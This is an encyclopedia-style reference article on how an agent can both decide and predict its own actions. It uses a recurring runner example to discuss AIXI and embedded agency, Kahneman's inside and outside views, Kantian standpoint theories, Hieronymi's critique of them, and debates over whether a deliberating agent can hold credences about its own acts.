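# Inside and outside views of one's own decisions: how an agent that is part of the world can reason about what it will do

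## What are the inside and outside views of one's own decision?

A person deciding what to do can take an inside or an outside view of the decision. On the inside view, she treats her options as open and works out which is best. On the outside view, she treats herself as part of the world, with causes and a history like any other part, and predicts what she will do. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all written about the difference, usually under different names, and they disagree about how the two views fit together.

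Suppose a woman who ran on 3 of the last 10 mornings is deciding tonight whether to run tomorrow. She can ask whether to run. The reasons that bear on this are the effects of running, such as better form for a race in May, an hour less sleep, and perhaps a sore knee. She can also ask whether she will run, and here her record over the last ten mornings matters a lot, along with the rain forecast and the late dinner she has just eaten. A fact can easily bear on one question without bearing on the other. If running would lower her blood pressure and she doesn't know this, the benefit is a good reason to run but no evidence that she will. Her habit of silencing the alarm is good evidence that she won't run, but it would be odd for her to offer it as a reason to stay in bed.

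When she asks whether to run, she takes the inside view of her decision and sees herself as an agent choosing among open options. She takes the outside view when she asks whether she will run, because she then regards herself as a mechanism with causes and a record of past behavior, and tries to predict what it will do.

A friend deciding whether to wait for the runner at the corner has only the outside view. The friend may have a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) of 0.3 that she will come. If all three runs fell on dry mornings and the forecast is for rain, the friend should lower it. The runner has the same evidence and more, but her position is unusual because she is about to settle the fact she would be estimating. Kant and his successors built theories of freedom on this difference, and psychologists have measured how well people forecast their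 own conduct.

The best-known modern treatment of the contrast is Thomas Nagel's. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) described objectivity as a way of understanding the world by stepping back from one's current view of it. A person forms a new conception of the world that includes her old view as one of its objects, and so sees herself "from without, as contained in the world". She can repeat the step, and Nagel later named a book, *The View from Nowhere*, after the far end of this process. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he meant the whole book to address the problem of how a person can combine what she sees from her own place in the world with an objective picture that includes her and her outlook.

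Nagel thought that stepping back could leave things out, including action. In the passage of the book reprinted as *Thomas Nagel on Free Will*, he writes that the doing of an act "seems to disappear when we think of the world objectively". There are nerve impulses and muscle movements, and even with sensations and feelings added "there is only what happens". He offered no solution, and Williams's review of the book, *A Passion for the Beyond*, picks out the closing remark of the chapter on free will, that "nothing approaching the truth has yet been said on this subject". The outside view of a decision requires less detachment than a view from nowhere, only as much as the friend at the corner already has.

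### Agents with a boundary and agents without one

Many formal theories of choice begin with an agent that cannot take an outside view of itself. They assume a Cartesian boundary, which separates the agent from the world except that observations come in and actions go out. The name comes from Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances.

The purest example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step *k*, with the last step at *m*, it chooses as follows:

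$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, and *q* is a program for it that represents one hypothesis about how the environment works. The formula includes a program if, given the actions as input, it prints exactly the observations and rewards in question. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple hypotheses dominate. AIXI multiplies the total future reward by these weights. Then, working back from the last step to the present, it sums over the possible observations and picks the best action at each step.

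AIXI's actions go into each program as input, so no program has to account for them, and the formula contains no probability that AIXI will take one action rather than another. A runner designed this way would have a credence that she will be fit in May if she runs and another that she will be fit in May if she doesn't, but no credence about whether she will run.

Hutter himself accepts the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". Its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule for choosing its next action based on past observations. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game computes his decisions.

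*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the same picture to show what it leaves out. Alexei, the player, sits outside his game. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she models and acts on. Every real agent is in Emmy's position, and the paper gives several connected reasons why she can't be cleanly separated from the rest of her world.

Emmy is smaller than the world she is part of, so she can't keep all of it in her head, as Alexei can with his game and every other game he might be playing. A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is, and "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Alexei can also treat his game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the input with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because she is inside the world she acts on.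 Which action she takes is "just another fact about the environment", and since she will take only one, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it even means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest. Other things in the environment can also resemble her or predict her, as the runner's friend predicts the runner after ten mornings of watching.

Finally, the runner is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can physically change her as well as give her information. A second glass of wine tonight alters the brain she will have when the alarm goes off, even though it gives her no information about the merits of running. She can also use this to her advantage by going to bed early, which affects the same brain.

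One way to try to repair AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct version, in which one universal distribution covers both actions and observations, and found mixed results. They considered an environment that only returns each action as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the new model gives to the true sequence of rewards falls to zero, although a person would spot the rule at once and AIXI's original model learns it. A standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the new model learn any deterministic environment. The action sequences that cause the failure are chosen by an imagined adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one.

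Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further in the same direction. They call agents like AIXI "decoupled". Their own agents instead learn about a "universe" that combines the environment with the agent's own policy. These agents start out uncertain about both and learn about both from the same history, which gives them an outside view of their own decisions in a precise sense. The approach does less to account for an agent's limited size, since the most general of these agents begins with a prior over all computable universes, far more than a person can hold in mind while making a decision.

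### The same words in psychology

The phrases "inside view" and "outside view" have a different meaning in psychology. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used them for two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view starts from her plan and the scenario she can imagine, while one who takes the outside view starts from the statistics of similar cases. They blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts.

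In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of work, the members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months to finish a full draft. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project ended about eight years later.

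Kahneman's inside and outside views are both ways of predicting what will happen. Suppose the runner pictures the alarm, the shoes by the door and the empty street, and concludes that she will be out by six. Kahneman would call this the inside view, but in the sense defined above it is an outside view of her decision, and probably a poor one, because she is predicting what she will do. When she asks whether running is worth the lost sleep, she is not predicting her choice, so Kahneman's distinction does not apply.

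The two meanings overlap when the similar cases are one's own past behavior. LessWrong, a community website about reasoning, gives an example in its entry *inside outside view*. Someone who thinks she can do 20 per cent of a project each day expects to finish in five days. But if she has finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, her record suggests she will take about 30 days. The runner's 3 mornings in 10 are the same kind of evidence, so they give an outside view in both senses.

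Other sources use the terms even more loosely. EA Forum's *inside vs outside view* quotes the writer Scott Alexander on whether to model the behaviour of depressed patients as brain chemistry or as rational choice, with rational choice as the "inside view". This is close to the contrast between a mechanism and a deciding agent, and has little to do with statistics. The same entry records proposals to drop the terms. Demski and Garrabrant use "outside" for the position of someone who sets up a decision problem and can try one agent after another in it.

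### Three assumptions in treating a choice as free

Saying that someone treats her choice as free can mean at least three things, and people arguing about whether this distorts her thinking go wrong when they confuse these meanings. The distinction below is this reference's own, not a standard one.

Openness is the assumption that one would carry out whichever option one chose. If the runner chooses to run, she runs, and if she chooses to stay in bed, she stays there. *Free Will, Inside and Out*, a Pioneer Works essay for general readers, uses the word for a different idea, taken from the philosopher Jenann Ismael. In Ismael's sense, a choice looks open to the chooser because she does not know what she will decide until she decides it. A woman who does not know she is locked in her bedroom could find her choice open in this sense, but it would not be open in the sense used here, because she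 could not leave if she chose to.

Independence is the assumption that one's choice carries no information about anything except its effects. Meulemans and colleagues attribute an assumption of this sort to causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, because it treats the choice as "an independent intervention on the world". An intervention sets a variable directly, disconnecting it from its usual causes. A defender might reply that the theory ignores the other information but doesn't deny that it exists. Either way, there is reason to doubt independence for embedded agents, because their choices have causes that can also affect other things.

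Setting the record aside means ignoring one's past behaviour when predicting what one will do. It is more a habit of thought than a belief about the world, and it is a mistake whenever the record would have improved the prediction.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. Suppose the runner has twisted her ankle on the stairs and will find out only when she gets up. She will stay at home whichever option she picks, so openness is false. But her choice still gives her no evidence about anything else, and she loses nothing by ignoring the ten mornings, since the injury will keep her at home either way.

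Suppose instead that this would be her first run, so she has no record to set aside, and that she would do whatever she chose. Suppose also that she may be short of iron, and that a shortage makes people reluctant to exercise. Choosing to stay in bed would then be a sign of a shortage but would not cause one, so only independence fails.

Suppose that before each of the 10 mornings, 3 of which she ran, she had decided in the evening whether to run and then kept to her decision. Both options seem open to her, and her choice need not be a sign of anything beyond its effects. But if her friend asks at lunchtime whether to count on her company, and she says yes because it is entirely up to her, she ignores her record, which is the best available evidence about what she will decide.

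The figure of 3 in 10 would also fit if she had resolved on all ten evenings to run the next morning and got up on only three. In that case the record counts against openness itself, because tonight's resolution is a weak guide to whether she will run at six. The friend's credence is the same in both histories, but a louder alarm would help in this one, whereas in the first she needs better reasons to run.

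### Determinism and fatalism

Someone who takes the outside view of herself seriously may go too far and become a fatalist, believing that the outcome will be the same whatever she decides. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. It can seem natural to slide from determinism to fatalism by thinking that if the state of the world tonight already fixes whether she will run tomorrow, she doesn't need to decide.

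The thought is mistaken. Suppose determinism is true and the runner will run. Then tonight's state of the world fixes both that she runs and how she comes to do it. She weighs the race against the sleep, decides to run, sets the alarm for six and gets up when it rings. The run depends on her decision, because without it she wouldn't set the alarm. Fatalism requires that she would end up running even if she decided to stay in bed, and determinism doesn't support that.

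Fatalism is true of some outcomes. A runner's decisions don't change when the sun rises, and if she has twisted her ankle, she will miss her run whatever she decides. The injury would stop her from running even in a world full of chance events, so an outcome can be beyond her influence whether or not determinism is true.

The claim that she would have stayed in bed if she had decided to is a counterfactual, since she did not decide to. In a deterministic world, a different decision would have required a different past or different laws, and one may object that this undermines the argument. It does raise the question of whether she could have decided otherwise. The essay from Pioneer Works contrasts deniers of free will, such as the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, with compatibilists. Sapolsky takes free will to be a "causeless cause" and finds no such thing in nature. For compatibilists,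 a choice belongs to a person if the causes that produce it run through her. They can therefore distinguish a prisoner who confesses openly from one who confesses under duress, while deniers see two confessions that were equally bound to happen.

Sapolsky's position doesn't support fatalism, however. Even if every choice has causes, choices can still have effects, and the runner's decision is still one of the causes of her run. If she concludes that deciding is pointless and goes to bed without setting the alarm, she will probably sleep through the morning as a result.

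## Does making a decision require thinking of oneself as free?

A runner who believes that physics has already determined what she will do tomorrow morning still has to decide whether to set her alarm. According to a long tradition in philosophy, she can't decide without setting that belief aside, because deciding requires thinking of herself as free. As long as she thinks of herself as a product of causes, she can only wait and see what happens. If that is right, she can't take the inside and outside views of her decision at the same time.

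The tradition goes back to Immanuel Kant, who claimed in the third chapter of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that every rational being with a will must act "under the idea of freedom". His argument starts from what it is to make a judgment. Suppose the runner weighs the race in May against an hour of sleep and judges that the race matters more. If she then learned that a drug in her tea had made her think so, she would see the judgment as something that had happened to her rather than a conclusion she had drawn. Kant thought that nobody can reason while knowingly taking direction from outside about how to judge, so a person who reasons has to regard her principles as her own. Since he understood the will as reason applied to action, he concluded that she has to regard her will as free.

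Kant thought he could avoid having to prove that anyone is free, because the laws that would hold for a really free being also hold for a being who can't act except under the idea of freedom. Of these laws, he cared most about the moral law, and the argument is a step towards showing that morality binds every rational being.

Kant also wanted to explain how a person can think of herself as both free and subject to the laws of nature. He argued that she can see herself from two standpoints. As part of the world of the senses, she acts from desires and preferences, which have causes like everything else in that world. As a rational being, she belongs to an "intelligible world" behind the appearances, where her will is subject only to the laws of reason. She can know almost nothing about herself as a member of that world, since introspection shows her only how she appears to herself.

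How to interpret and assess these arguments is still controversial, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good*. The Kant scholar Andrews Reath, for instance, interprets acting under the idea of freedom as a commitment to standards of correctness. If he is right, the runner acts under the idea of freedom when she treats her judgment about the race as one she ought to get right, and she doesn't seem to need any opinion about what causes that judgment.

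### From two worlds to two standpoints

Modern versions of the theory usually keep Kant's standpoints and drop the hidden world. The most influential is Christine Korsgaard's, which Tenenbaum quotes and criticises in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*. Korsgaard holds that "you must choose as if you were free", and that doing so is "quite consistent with believing yourself to be fully determined". She asks you to imagine that neuroscientists have programmed a device in your brain to control your mind. You decide to spend the morning working, and it immediately occurs to you that the device must have produced that decision. Guessing what the device will make you do next won't help you decide what to do, so you have to ignore the device and decide. For Korsgaard, freedom is a feature of the standpoint from which people make decisions, whatever causes those decisions.

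Hilary Bok defends a less demanding version of this view. On her account, the alternatives a person must consider when deliberating are the acts they would perform if they chose to, and determinism doesn't rule these out. Bok keeps the two standpoints because practical and theoretical reasoning have different purposes, and a person with a complete causal theory of themselves would still have to decide what to do.

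Korsgaard and Bok differ on a good deal, but the general case for separate standpoints can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Someone who is making a decision must regard at least two options as open.
2. Someone who regards herself as part of the causal order must regard at most one option as open.
3. Nobody can coherently regard the same options in both ways at once.
4. So nobody can coherently make a decision while regarding herself as part of the causal order.

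She can accept the conclusion and still believe in determinism, as Korsgaard says, provided she does not use that belief when she decides. The argument is valid only if "open" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

Tenenbaum raises a prior objection to the brain device example. He thinks Korsgaard moves from the fact that a belief has no bearing on a decision to the claim that one must decide as if the belief were false. He offers a parallel case, in which someone believes that no infinitely wise God created the world. This belief doesn't help her choose what to do today, but it doesn't follow that she must choose as if such a God had created it. Learning that she was free wouldn't help her choose whether to work either, so the same reasoning would imply that everyone must decide as if determinism were true.

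He grants that the two cases differ. Determinism seems to imply something about which alternatives a person has, and those alternatives matter to deliberation. A person who realises that he can't win the New York marathon stops planning to win it. If determinism ruled out every option but one the way lack of talent rules out winning a marathon, a determinist would have nothing left to deliberate about.

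Tenenbaum also doubts that Kant would have accepted the modern version. Kant wrote in the same chapter that if freedom contradicted nature, we would have to give up freedom. This is far from the claim that people can decide as if they were free whatever they believe about determinism. The modern version also doesn't easily support Kant's conclusion about morality. Even if everyone must act as if she were free, and any free being is subject to the moral law, it doesn't follow that everyone must act as if she were subject to the moral law, because people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

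### What has to be open?

Whether Step 1 is plausible depends on what it means for an option to be open. On a strong reading, it could mean that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together don't rule the option out. A convinced determinist would then contradict herself whenever she decided what to have for breakfast, yet determinists seem to make such decisions without difficulty. A defender of the strong reading can reply that they contradict themselves without noticing, which is possible, since people hold contradictory beliefs about many things. But the defender then needs some reason to think that determinists rely on a belief in an undetermined future when they deliberate, and a weaker belief seems to explain everything they do.

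Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom have all proposed conditions for deliberation that are weaker than believing oneself to be undetermined. They differ over the details, but their conditions are of two kinds. A deliberating person may need to be uncertain what she will do, or she may need to believe that her deliberation makes a difference to what she does.

First, uncertainty is compatible with determinism. The runner may be convinced that tonight's state of the world fixes whether she runs tomorrow, but she doesn't know which outcome it fixes. Running and staying in bed are therefore both consistent with everything she regards as settled. Philosophers call this epistemic openness, because it depends on what she knows and believes and not on what the laws of nature allow. Similarly, the state of the world may fix next year's weather, but no one can use it to predict that weather.

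Uncertainty isn't enough by itself, however. In a well-known example from Peter van Inwagen, someone is in a room with two doors and believes that one is locked, but doesn't know which. She is uncertain which door she will leave by, yet she can't decide to leave by the left-hand door, because for all she knows it won't open. She can only decide to try it. She lacks openness in the sense defined earlier, which here is the belief that she would leave by whichever door she chose. A runner whose evening resolutions usually fail is in a similar position.

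An agent can deliberate between options she believes are open to her, even if one of them is not. A runner who has twisted her ankle without knowing it can still deliberate about whether to run, although she will stay at home whatever she decides.

A person who is deciding has to believe that what she does depends on what she decides. This belief is compatible with causation, since it is a belief that her decision has an effect. It is less clear whether she also has to be uncertain about what she will decide. The best argument that she doesn't depends on examples in which someone knows what she will decide before she has decided.

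### How a deterministic procedure can have options

According to step 2, someone who takes a causal view of herself must regard at most one option as open. This seems much less plausible if the causes of her action include a process that compares options than if they simply push her along. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used the idea of such a process in 2008 to explain what people mean when they say they could do something.

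His model is an old and simple kind of planning program. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, with the state that each action leads to. The program keeps a list of reachable states, which at first holds only the starting state. It applies each action to each state on the list and adds the results. If the goal turns up on the list, the program has found a plan. Suppose the start is lying in bed, the goal is being on the river path, and the actions are getting up, putting on shoes and going out of the door. The program will mark standing, wearing shoes and being in the street as reachable before any action is taken. It has to treat the basic actions as available from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

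To choose between plans, the program needs a way to rank their results. Suppose it gives running a score of 5 and staying in bed a score of 3, then outputs the plan with the higher score. The program is deterministic, so it will output running every time it gets these inputs. It still has to calculate the score for staying in bed. Deleting that calculation wouldn't change today's output. But if rain lowered the score for running to 2 tomorrow, the shortened program would still output running, while the full program would output staying in bed.

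On Yudkowsky's account, the sense that one could do something is what it feels like to have marked it as reachable. "She could run" means that a certain series of actions would get her to the river path if she chose to take them. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that she will run, because it may be physically impossible that she will choose to. In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), he adds that a person feels free when she believes she can carry out each of several actions without interference, doesn't yet know which one she will take, and is still judging their consequences by her emotions and morals. She may not feel free in a jail cell, or when a decision is so strongly forced that she never doubts what she will do. He thinks the feeling, understood this way, is usually accurate.

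The planner is a counterexample to step 2. A full causal description of it will mention the options it compares, because comparing them is one of the causes of its output. Step 1 requires only that a person *regard* several options as open while she decides. A list of options is enough for that, even though only one of them was ever going to happen and the others exist only as entries on the list. A person who understood that her own brain worked like the planner would have no reason to stop considering the other options.

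It is less certain that human brains work like this, since Yudkowsky argues from the design of programs and from introspection and doesn't report experiments on how people represent their options. A familiar objection to reading "could" as "would if she chose" is that a man with a severe phobia of dogs would stroke a dog if he chose to, yet many people would say he can't, because he may be incapable of choosing to. So this reading may not cover everything people want from free will, especially where blame is involved. It seems to be enough for deliberation, since the man can at least consider stroking the dog.

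Before the planner compares its options, it is uncertain in the sense that it has not ranked them, and the comparison removes this uncertainty. A forecast of the planner's output would be separate information. If someone had run the same program on the same inputs yesterday and stored the result in a file for today's program to read, today's program could still calculate both scores and choose by them. It would have to, unless someone had rewritten it to copy the file.

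### Why the chooser seems to have no causes

Yudkowsky suggests that the many people who think a deterministic process can't have options go wrong by considering their motives one at a time. A man deciding whether to run into a burning orphanage might notice that his empathy with the children doesn't force him to go in, since he would stay out if he had to prevent a nuclear war in the building next door. He finds that neither his fear nor anything he learned from his parents forces his decision either. He concludes that something other than these motives must settle it, and calls this his free will, but he overlooks that the motives may settle it together.

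Another conjecture is that the puzzle comes from the way a brain learns to predict things. Someone who turns a rock over soon stops being surprised by it. She can't predict the specks of static on a television screen, but they don't matter, so she learns to ignore them. A live mouse keeps surprising her and holds her attention. On this conjecture, her brain comes to treat the surprise as a quality of the mouse, much as people treat funniness as a quality of jokes.

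She then finds the same pattern in her own mind. Ideas and plans come to her that she couldn't have predicted a moment before, yet they tend towards particular ends. So she pictures an inner chooser that is unpredictable by nature. In the conjecture, this chooser is called the Active Self.

Being unpredictable by nature is more than being hard to predict. Someone who doesn't understand a complicated clock may find its behaviour surprising, but she attributes this to her own ignorance and expects to find gears inside. She can't imagine the Active Self, the chooser, as having a mechanism that fixes its choices. She can accept that hunger inclines her to want food, because an inclination leaves the chooser something to do. But the more reliably her choices can be predicted from a cause, the more that cause seems to threaten her freedom.

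This would explain why the argument for separate standpoints is so persuasive. But the account describes a picture of the self that is common among people who write philosophy, and other people have different pictures. Some practitioners of Haitian Vodou routinely hear instructions from spirits, and some people who meditate report that the inner chooser has disappeared. The picture doesn't fit some everyday behaviour either. A man trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette and think of a clever way to get one from the bottom of his father's bag, but he would probably not say that he exercised his free will. On this account, decisions are real, but nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self. The account leaves open what free will is, if it is anything.

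The conjecture rests on introspection, reports from other cultures and general ideas about learning, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, it doesn't refute step 2, because an intuition can have an unflattering origin and still be correct. The planner is a stronger objection to step 2, because it has what step 2 says a causal view can't contain.

### Certain, and still up to her

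In *Prediction And Decision*, a talk to the Aristotelian Society in May, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) argues for dropping the metaphor of standpoints altogether, because it "brings more confusion than clarity" once philosophers have given up the rest of Kant's theory. The Society publishes final versions of its talks in its *Proceedings*, so details of the argument may still change.

She replaces the two standpoints with two questions, the same two that the runner can ask about tomorrow morning. Her handout, *Decision and Prediction*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with another who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, the first because of the evidence and the second because she has chosen to lose for the sake of something she wants. The difference between the questions doesn't imply that a person has to stop thinking about one to think about the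 other.

Hieronymi agrees with the standpoint theorists that a prediction can never take the place of a decision. Suppose neuroscientists can control a woman's thoughts through a chip in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her belief won't make her walk. To walk intentionally, she has to decide to, so the neuroscientists have to make her decide. She will decide to walk because the sun is out or because she wants some air, not because she has evidence that she will.

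Standpoint theorists tend to draw two further conclusions from cases like this, and Hieronymi rejects both. One is that a person can or must ignore predictions about herself when she decides. But the player who expects to lose might sensibly throw the match to save her strength. The woman with the chip might decide to walk at eleven because she is going to walk anyway and would rather not wait. The prediction is then a good reason for going early. Korsgaard's case is almost the same but has the opposite result. The difference seems to be that the person in Korsgaard's case doesn't know the device's program, so she can't tell what it will do next and thinking about it is useless. If she knew the program, she might find plenty of uses for it. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, still see a hard problem in how someone can use evidence of this sort without turning her decision into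 an estimate of what she will do.

The other conclusion is that nobody can reasonably make a decision about something she already regards as certain. Against this, Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to a person's efforts. A person's eventual death is both, and she would be unreasonable to try to decide whether to die some day. Someone with a genetic condition may be uncertain whether she will fall ill, but if nothing she does can affect it, her uncertainty doesn't give her anything to decide.

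Suppose a woman is certain that she will marry her partner, because she knows what she cares about and what will convince her. Her best friend is certain for the same reasons. The marriage still depends completely on her decision, and she is certain of the marriage partly because she is certain how she will decide. If she treated the wedding like her death, as something that would happen whatever she did, she would be making the fatalist's mistake, and the wedding might not happen.

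This gives Hieronymi a reply to the four-step argument. A person who is deciding has to regard the future as open, but only in the sense that it depends on her decision. She can consistently also regard it as certain, or as fixed by causes, because that is closed in a different sense. Hieronymi doubts that she also has to picture a future in which she does the other thing. A person can settle the question of whether two times two is four, to which "no" is a possible answer, without picturing a world in which it isn't.

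A standpoint theorist can reply that the bride is certain because she has gone through the reasons and, in effect, made up her mind. Philosophers call this practical knowledge, which is knowing what one will do because one has decided to do it. The bride's certainty, unlike the friend's, does not rest on evidence, so she never had to combine a decision with a certain prediction. This is a good reply, and Hieronymi concedes part of it. Someone who tries to predict her own choice by going through the considerations that will convince her is quite likely to be convinced by them in the process, and she will then have decided as well as predicted.

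Hieronymi answers the reply with an example in which a person's certainty about what she will do comes from testimony, not from her own view of the reasons. A woman faces a complicated and momentous decision, such as whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will do it, and she trusts her friend. "Yes, I know I will," she says. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. Over the following weeks she comes to see them that way, and she decides to adopt. If the standpoint theorist were right, she would have to suspend her trust in her friend, or at least lose sight of it, to decide. Hieronymi thinks this is backwards, because as the reasons become clear to the woman, she has more and more cause to think that her friend was right.

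In another of her examples, adapted here to the runner, a woman pays the neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to run each morning. One morning she wakes up, hears the rain and loses her resolve, but she remains confident that they will change her mind. A few minutes later she does change her mind, and goes. She never needs to forget about the neuroscientists, and she can't be relying on an earlier decision, because she has just abandoned it.

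The people in these stories may not really be certain. Friends and therapists are sometimes wrong, so the woman considering adoption should perhaps have a credence of 0.95 that she will adopt, and a standpoint theorist could say that the remaining 0.05 leaves her room to decide. Some decision theorists would reject even the 0.95, because they think a person can't assign probabilities to her options while she deliberates about them. Hájek argues against this thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. But the remaining 0.05 is a poor defence of separate standpoints. Someone who can decide while she is 95 per cent sure of the outcome, on evidence about what she is like, is already taking the outside view of her decision while she makes it. The theorist can still maintain that she couldn't decide if she were completely certain of the outcome, but hardly anyone is completely certain about her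 future conduct anyway.

Another reason to think the missing 0.05 isn't what makes the decision possible is that the woman would have just as much to think about if her friend's record were better and her credence rose to 0.99. She would still have to work out whether she could afford to look after a child and whether she wanted to, and she couldn't learn either directly from her friend's forecast. The forecast does give her a hint, because a friend who expects her to find the reasons convincing presumably thinks they are convincing. But her friend may not have expected her to take the hint and stop thinking, and the forecast would be less reliable if she did.

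If Hieronymi is right, uncertainty and deliberation usually go together only because people rarely have good forecasts of their own decisions. On this view, a deliberating person must believe that the outcome depends on what she decides. A confident forecast causes trouble only when it is of something she would not have herself do, as when the runner is sure that she will switch off the alarm.

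## Can a person have a probability for an act she is still deciding on?

The woman who trusted her friend's forecast seemed to have a credence of about 0.95 that she would adopt a child, although she hadn't yet decided to. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would deny that she could have such a credence. Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to give people subjective probabilities for things under their own control, and Levi put the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, a friend can have a credence of 0.3 that the runner will get up on a given morning, and so can the runner herself a week earlier, but she has no credence about it while she is deciding whether to get up.

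*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. If a runner who is deciding whether to get up is 30 per cent sure that she will, her case is consistent with the weak thesis but not the strong one.

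Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended the strong thesis but corrected the weak one, because a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability is 0 that the share of heads will fail to settle at one half, but this is logically possible. Levi therefore required only that each option remain a "serious possibility", meaning it is compatible with everything the person fully believes. Even this requirement may be too strong. If Hieronymi has described her bride correctly, the bride is certain that she will marry and still has to decide to. Both versions of the weak thesis would then be false, and so would the strong thesis, since certainty is a kind of credence. But Spohn and Levi have separate arguments against credences like the bride's.

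### A bet on one's own act

One of these arguments starts from how philosophers measure credences. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it, and the simplest test is a bet. The friend at the corner, who is 70 per cent sure that the runner will stay in bed, will pay up to 2.80 for a ticket that pays 4 if the runner stays in bed, and up to 14 for one that pays 20. The highest price is 0.7 of the payout in both cases, so 0.7 is a reasonable measure of the strength of the friend's belief.

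Now suppose that the alarm has rung and the runner is deciding whether to get up. Running is worth 10 to her and staying in bed is worth 8, so without a bet she will run. Someone offers her a ticket that pays *S* if she stays in bed. It costs *qS*, where *q* is the price as a fraction of the stake. She can combine either act with either answer to the offer:

| | She runs | She stays in bed |
|---|---|---|
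| She refuses the ticket | 10 | 8 |
| She buys the ticket | 10 − *qS* | 8 + *S* − *qS* |

If she buys the ticket and runs, she simply loses the price. Buying it and staying in bed is better than refusing it and running whenever

$$8 + S - qS > 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < 1 - \frac{2}{S}$$

If the ticket pays 4, she gains by buying it and staying in bed at any price below 0.5 of the stake. If it pays 20, she gains at any price below 0.9 of the stake. If it pays 2 or less, she won't buy it at any price. These prices depend on the stake and on the gap of 2 between her options. If they were her credences, she would be 50, 90 and 0 per cent sure of the same act on the same morning.

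A ticket that pays if she runs gives an equally strange result. She will pay any price below the full stake for it, because she can make sure of winning. With stakes of 4, her limits, as fractions of the stake, are 0.5 for staying in bed and 1 for running. These add up to 1.5, but the probabilities of two alternatives can't add up to more than 1.

Spohn concluded that a person's readiness to bet on her own act depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds. Since he thought credences show up in bets, he saw no place for credences about one's own acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare Ramsey's model to a bank of switches. A person turns each switch on or off, and the pattern reveals what she believes about the rest of the world. A bet on how she will set one of the switches only adds a prize for setting it that way.

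The arithmetic is right, but it may show only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. Rabinowicz replied that betting prices stop matching probabilities whenever the offer of a bet affects the event it is about, and that people can still have probabilities for such events. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. It doesn't follow that he had no credence before the bet was offered. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In his view, credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but coherent.

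So the betting argument works only if a credence is just a disposition to bet. Liu and Price accept this limitation and claim only that the thesis holds within Ramsey's model.

Rabinowicz also objected that someone might doubt whether she would do an act even if she had bet on it. She would then be wary of a ticket that cost nearly as much as it could pay. Levi answered that the example rules out this doubt. Buying the ticket and running is one of the runner's options, and for Levi an option must be something she fully believes she would carry out if she chose it. He calls this assumption efficaciousness, which is much the same as openness. If she doesn't trust herself to run after buying the ticket, running isn't yet an option for her, and she is only estimating what she will do later. Levi allows her to have a credence about that.

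This seems right about the runner whose evening resolutions usually fail. When she thinks in the evening about the next morning, she is in much the same position as her friend, and a small bet would measure her credence as well as it measures the friend's. But Levi's answer doesn't help against Hájek's example, in which the bet itself changes the credence.

### Would certainty leave her without a choice?

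Levi says that a person could have a credence about her own act, but that it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. He doesn't say that such a credence would be incoherent. His main argument is about what would happen if she used it as she uses her other credences, to set prices and calculate expected utility.

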